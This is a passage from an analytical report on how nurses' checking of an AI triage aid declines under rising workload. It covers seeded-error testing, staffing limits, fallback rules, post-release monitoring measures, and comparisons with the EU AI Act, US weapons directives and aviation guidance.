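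The hospital could have pairs of nurses triage simulated patients who arrive at 12, 24, 36, 24 and then 12 an hour. The last two phases would show whether the nurses start checking again when demand falls. Another group should work at 12 an hour throughout, because otherwise practice or tiredness could explain a difference between the first and last phases. Testing each arrival rate without the aid as well would show whether the aid helps or harms busy nurses.

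Some of the aid's proposals need to be deliberately wrong. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, recommends a similar "forced error" mode in its guide to human oversight. In its example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, which the doctor has to notice and correct. AESIA recommends using this mode before release and in training, with cases like those in real use. It does not suggest varying how quickly those cases arrive.

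A useful test needs many errors. If nurses catch 80% of errors when quiet and 50% when busy, about 40 errors at each workload level would usually reveal the difference, but they would probably not reveal a fall from 80% to 70%. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a pair of nurses meets 40 errors in about 11 hours at the busiest level but needs 33 hours at the quietest, so the hospital needs many pairs or long quiet phases. Making more proposals wrong would shorten the test, but nurses might become more suspicious than they would be at work. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a test with added errors may overstate how well nurses will check at work.

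Suppose the test gives these results, while the nurses' trust ratings stay the same:

| Phase | Patients per hour | Wrong proposals caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 80% |
| 2 | 24 | 60% |
| 3 | 36 | 20% |
| 4 | 24 | 40% |
| 5 | 12 | 75% |

Checking declined well before the nurses ran out of time, so the timeline estimate was too optimistic. The nurses also caught fewer errors after the rush than before it, though the rate was 24 patients an hour both times. With 40 errors in each phase, that difference could be due to chance, but it is large enough to justify planning for a slow recovery.

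The hospital should also record how often nurses accepted correct proposals, whether they opened the patient's notes, and how long patients waited. Waiting times matter because nurses could catch every error but work so slowly that a patient deteriorates in the queue.

### Setting limits and fallbacks

If the hospital wants nurses to catch at least 70% of errors, linear interpolation between the first two results gives a limit of 18 patients an hour for two nurses, or 9 per nurse. At that rate, 36 patients an hour would require four nurses. Because checking recovers slowly, the hospital might call in a third nurse when arrivals pass 18 an hour and keep her until they fall below 14.

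When nurses become too busy to check the aid, the system could stop it from placing anyone in the two least urgent categories until a nurse has checked the proposal. Unchecked patients would stay in the middle category, although a large middle category would make it harder to find those who need help soonest. Switching the aid off would be worse, because two nurses can triage only 17 patients an hour without it. With 36 arriving, the queue would grow by 19 every hour.

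The hospital also needs a fallback that works when no nurse notices a problem. Suppose the aid dangerously underrates the urgency of 5% of patients. If nurses see 12 patients an hour and catch 80% of these errors, they miss about one every eight hours. If they see 36 patients an hour and catch only 20%, they miss about 12 every eight hours, a twelvefold increase from three times as many patients.

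A separate fixed rule could send anyone with a dangerously low oxygen level straight to a doctor, whatever urgency the aid proposes. If it caught half of the remaining errors, the nurses and the rule together would still miss about six times as many errors per hour as the nurses alone miss on a normal day. The rule would also send doctors more patients, some of them unnecessarily, so the hospital would have to check whether the doctors could cope.

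### Watching for the change after release

Three measures can show whether checking is declining in real use, although each has other possible explanations.

| Measure | Warning sign as patients per nurse increase | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval time, from proposal to confirmation | More approvals take less time than reading the proposal would | The nurse reached the same view while talking to the patient |
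| Override rate, the share of proposals that nurses change | Nurses change fewer proposals | The epidemic brings many similar, easy cases |
| Missed errors, found by reassessing a random sample of confirmed patients | Nurses confirm more wrong proposals | The aid is less accurate for the new disease |

The hospital should compare these measures with the number of patients per nurse, because monthly averages can hide a large change. Suppose nurses override 10% of proposals on 27 normal days and 3% on three epidemic days with three times as many patients. The monthly average is still about 8%.

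AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did, which makes the override rate easy to calculate. Missed errors take more work to find. If nurses confirm wrong proposals for 1% of patients in quiet periods and 4% in busy ones, the hospital would have to reassess about 400 patients from each type of period to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Staff can do this later from records, but the results will come too late to help those patients.

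Seeding errors during real use would give faster results, but AESIA advises against it because a planted error could become a real one. Airport security avoids this problem by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners afterwards. A triage aid would need fictional patients, who would take up nurses' time when they can least spare it.

### What the rules require

#### European AI rules

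The EU's AI Act classifies emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Its provision on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

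Article 14 does not mention workload or require tests at different levels of demand. A regulator could argue that oversight is not "effective" if it disappears in an epidemic, especially as the measures must suit the context of use. But a provider could point to a warning about automation bias, an override button and a training course. The nurses in this case already know that the aid makes mistakes, so greater awareness would not give them time to find the mistakes.

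AESIA's non-binding guide recommends that a person usually validate every action in high-risk uses, even at high volume. For two nurses with 36 patients an hour, this would take 150% of their time. The guide also calls for extra attention to training when a new version is introduced, but a tripled caseload can change how people use the existing version.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, which may include a triage aid regulated as a medical device. EU legislators postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, partly because the technical standards were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation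 Timeline* adds that the amendment that postponed them also revised the requirements for monitoring systems after release.

Providers that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. The standard on human oversight was still under development, so its drafters could add a test across changing workloads.

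#### US weapons rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) comes closer to requiring such tests. It requires realistic testing and training. Operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must also monitor whether changes in the system or its operating environment call for more tests. Before senior officials approve a weapon for use, they must verify that someone is monitoring changes in its environment, data and use that could contribute to failures.

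The directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction as possible causes of failure. This could include a rise in demand that stops operators from checking the system, but the directive never mentions workload. A test could be "realistic" at one tempo and still miss what happens when the tempo changes.

Some supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships from sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, though they still need testing. These systems are also the most likely to leave operators no time to check. The Patriot crews faced this problem in 2003, when they had about a minute to decide.

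The directive may also have changed. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had ordered an update, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it compressed testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that officials had 90 days, until early September, to rewrite the directive.

A Senate committee approved a draft law that would make the existing review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft law would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could include cases where a crew noticed a wrong classification and held fire, which the Patriot reports left out. However, the Pentagon office that checks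 the tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

#### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA asks applicants to identify the users, describe their tasks, explain how the work is divided between person and system, and consider how urgent a situation is when deciding when to show an explanation. This fits well with the first steps of the triage procedure, but the paper does not include a test of whether people keep checking as their workload rises and falls.

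EASA's older rules for large aeroplanes deal with workload more directly. Manufacturers must show that the minimum crew is large enough, accounting for each person's workload, emergencies and the possibility that one pilot becomes incapacitated. This covers a surge in demand and the sudden loss of a crew member. But a crew can have enough capacity to fly safely and still stop checking one automated function, so the seeded errors would still be useful.

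### Changes that nobody foresaw

No hospital can list everything that might happen. It might prepare for an epidemic and then lose its laboratory computers in a cyberattack, leaving nurses to telephone for every test result. A long list of foreseen shifts could also make managers too confident that the aid is safe in all conditions.

Resilience engineers, who study how organisations cope with surprises, accept this objection. David Woods (*The theory of graceful extensibility*, 2018) argues that every system has a limited capacity to adapt and will eventually meet events beyond it. Designers should therefore show when that capacity is running out and arrange for others to help before it is gone.

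For the hospital, one such signal is the number of minutes nurses have per patient. It is 10 on a typical day, 6.7 at the limit of 18 patients an hour, and 3.3 in the epidemic. An epidemic, a bus crash and illness among the nurses would all lower it, so the hospital does not need to predict which will happen. The cyberattack would not lower it, because it adds work without adding patients or removing nurses. But nurses in a cyberattack would still approve more proposals too quickly to have read them, so the hospital should watch approval times too.

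If the aid started to misjudge a new disease while the nurses were no busier than usual, neither signal would reveal it. The random sample of confirmed patients might, but only after some delay. Resilience engineers also draw their ideas largely from case studies of accidents and successful recoveries, so there is less evidence on how well a particular warning works.

Someone also needs the authority and the means to respond to a warning. A supervisor who sees the time per patient fall below 6.7 minutes has to be able to call in nurses or send ambulances elsewhere. In a regional epidemic, neighbouring hospitals may be full too, so the hospital may have to pay for reserve staff during quiet months when they seem unnecessary.
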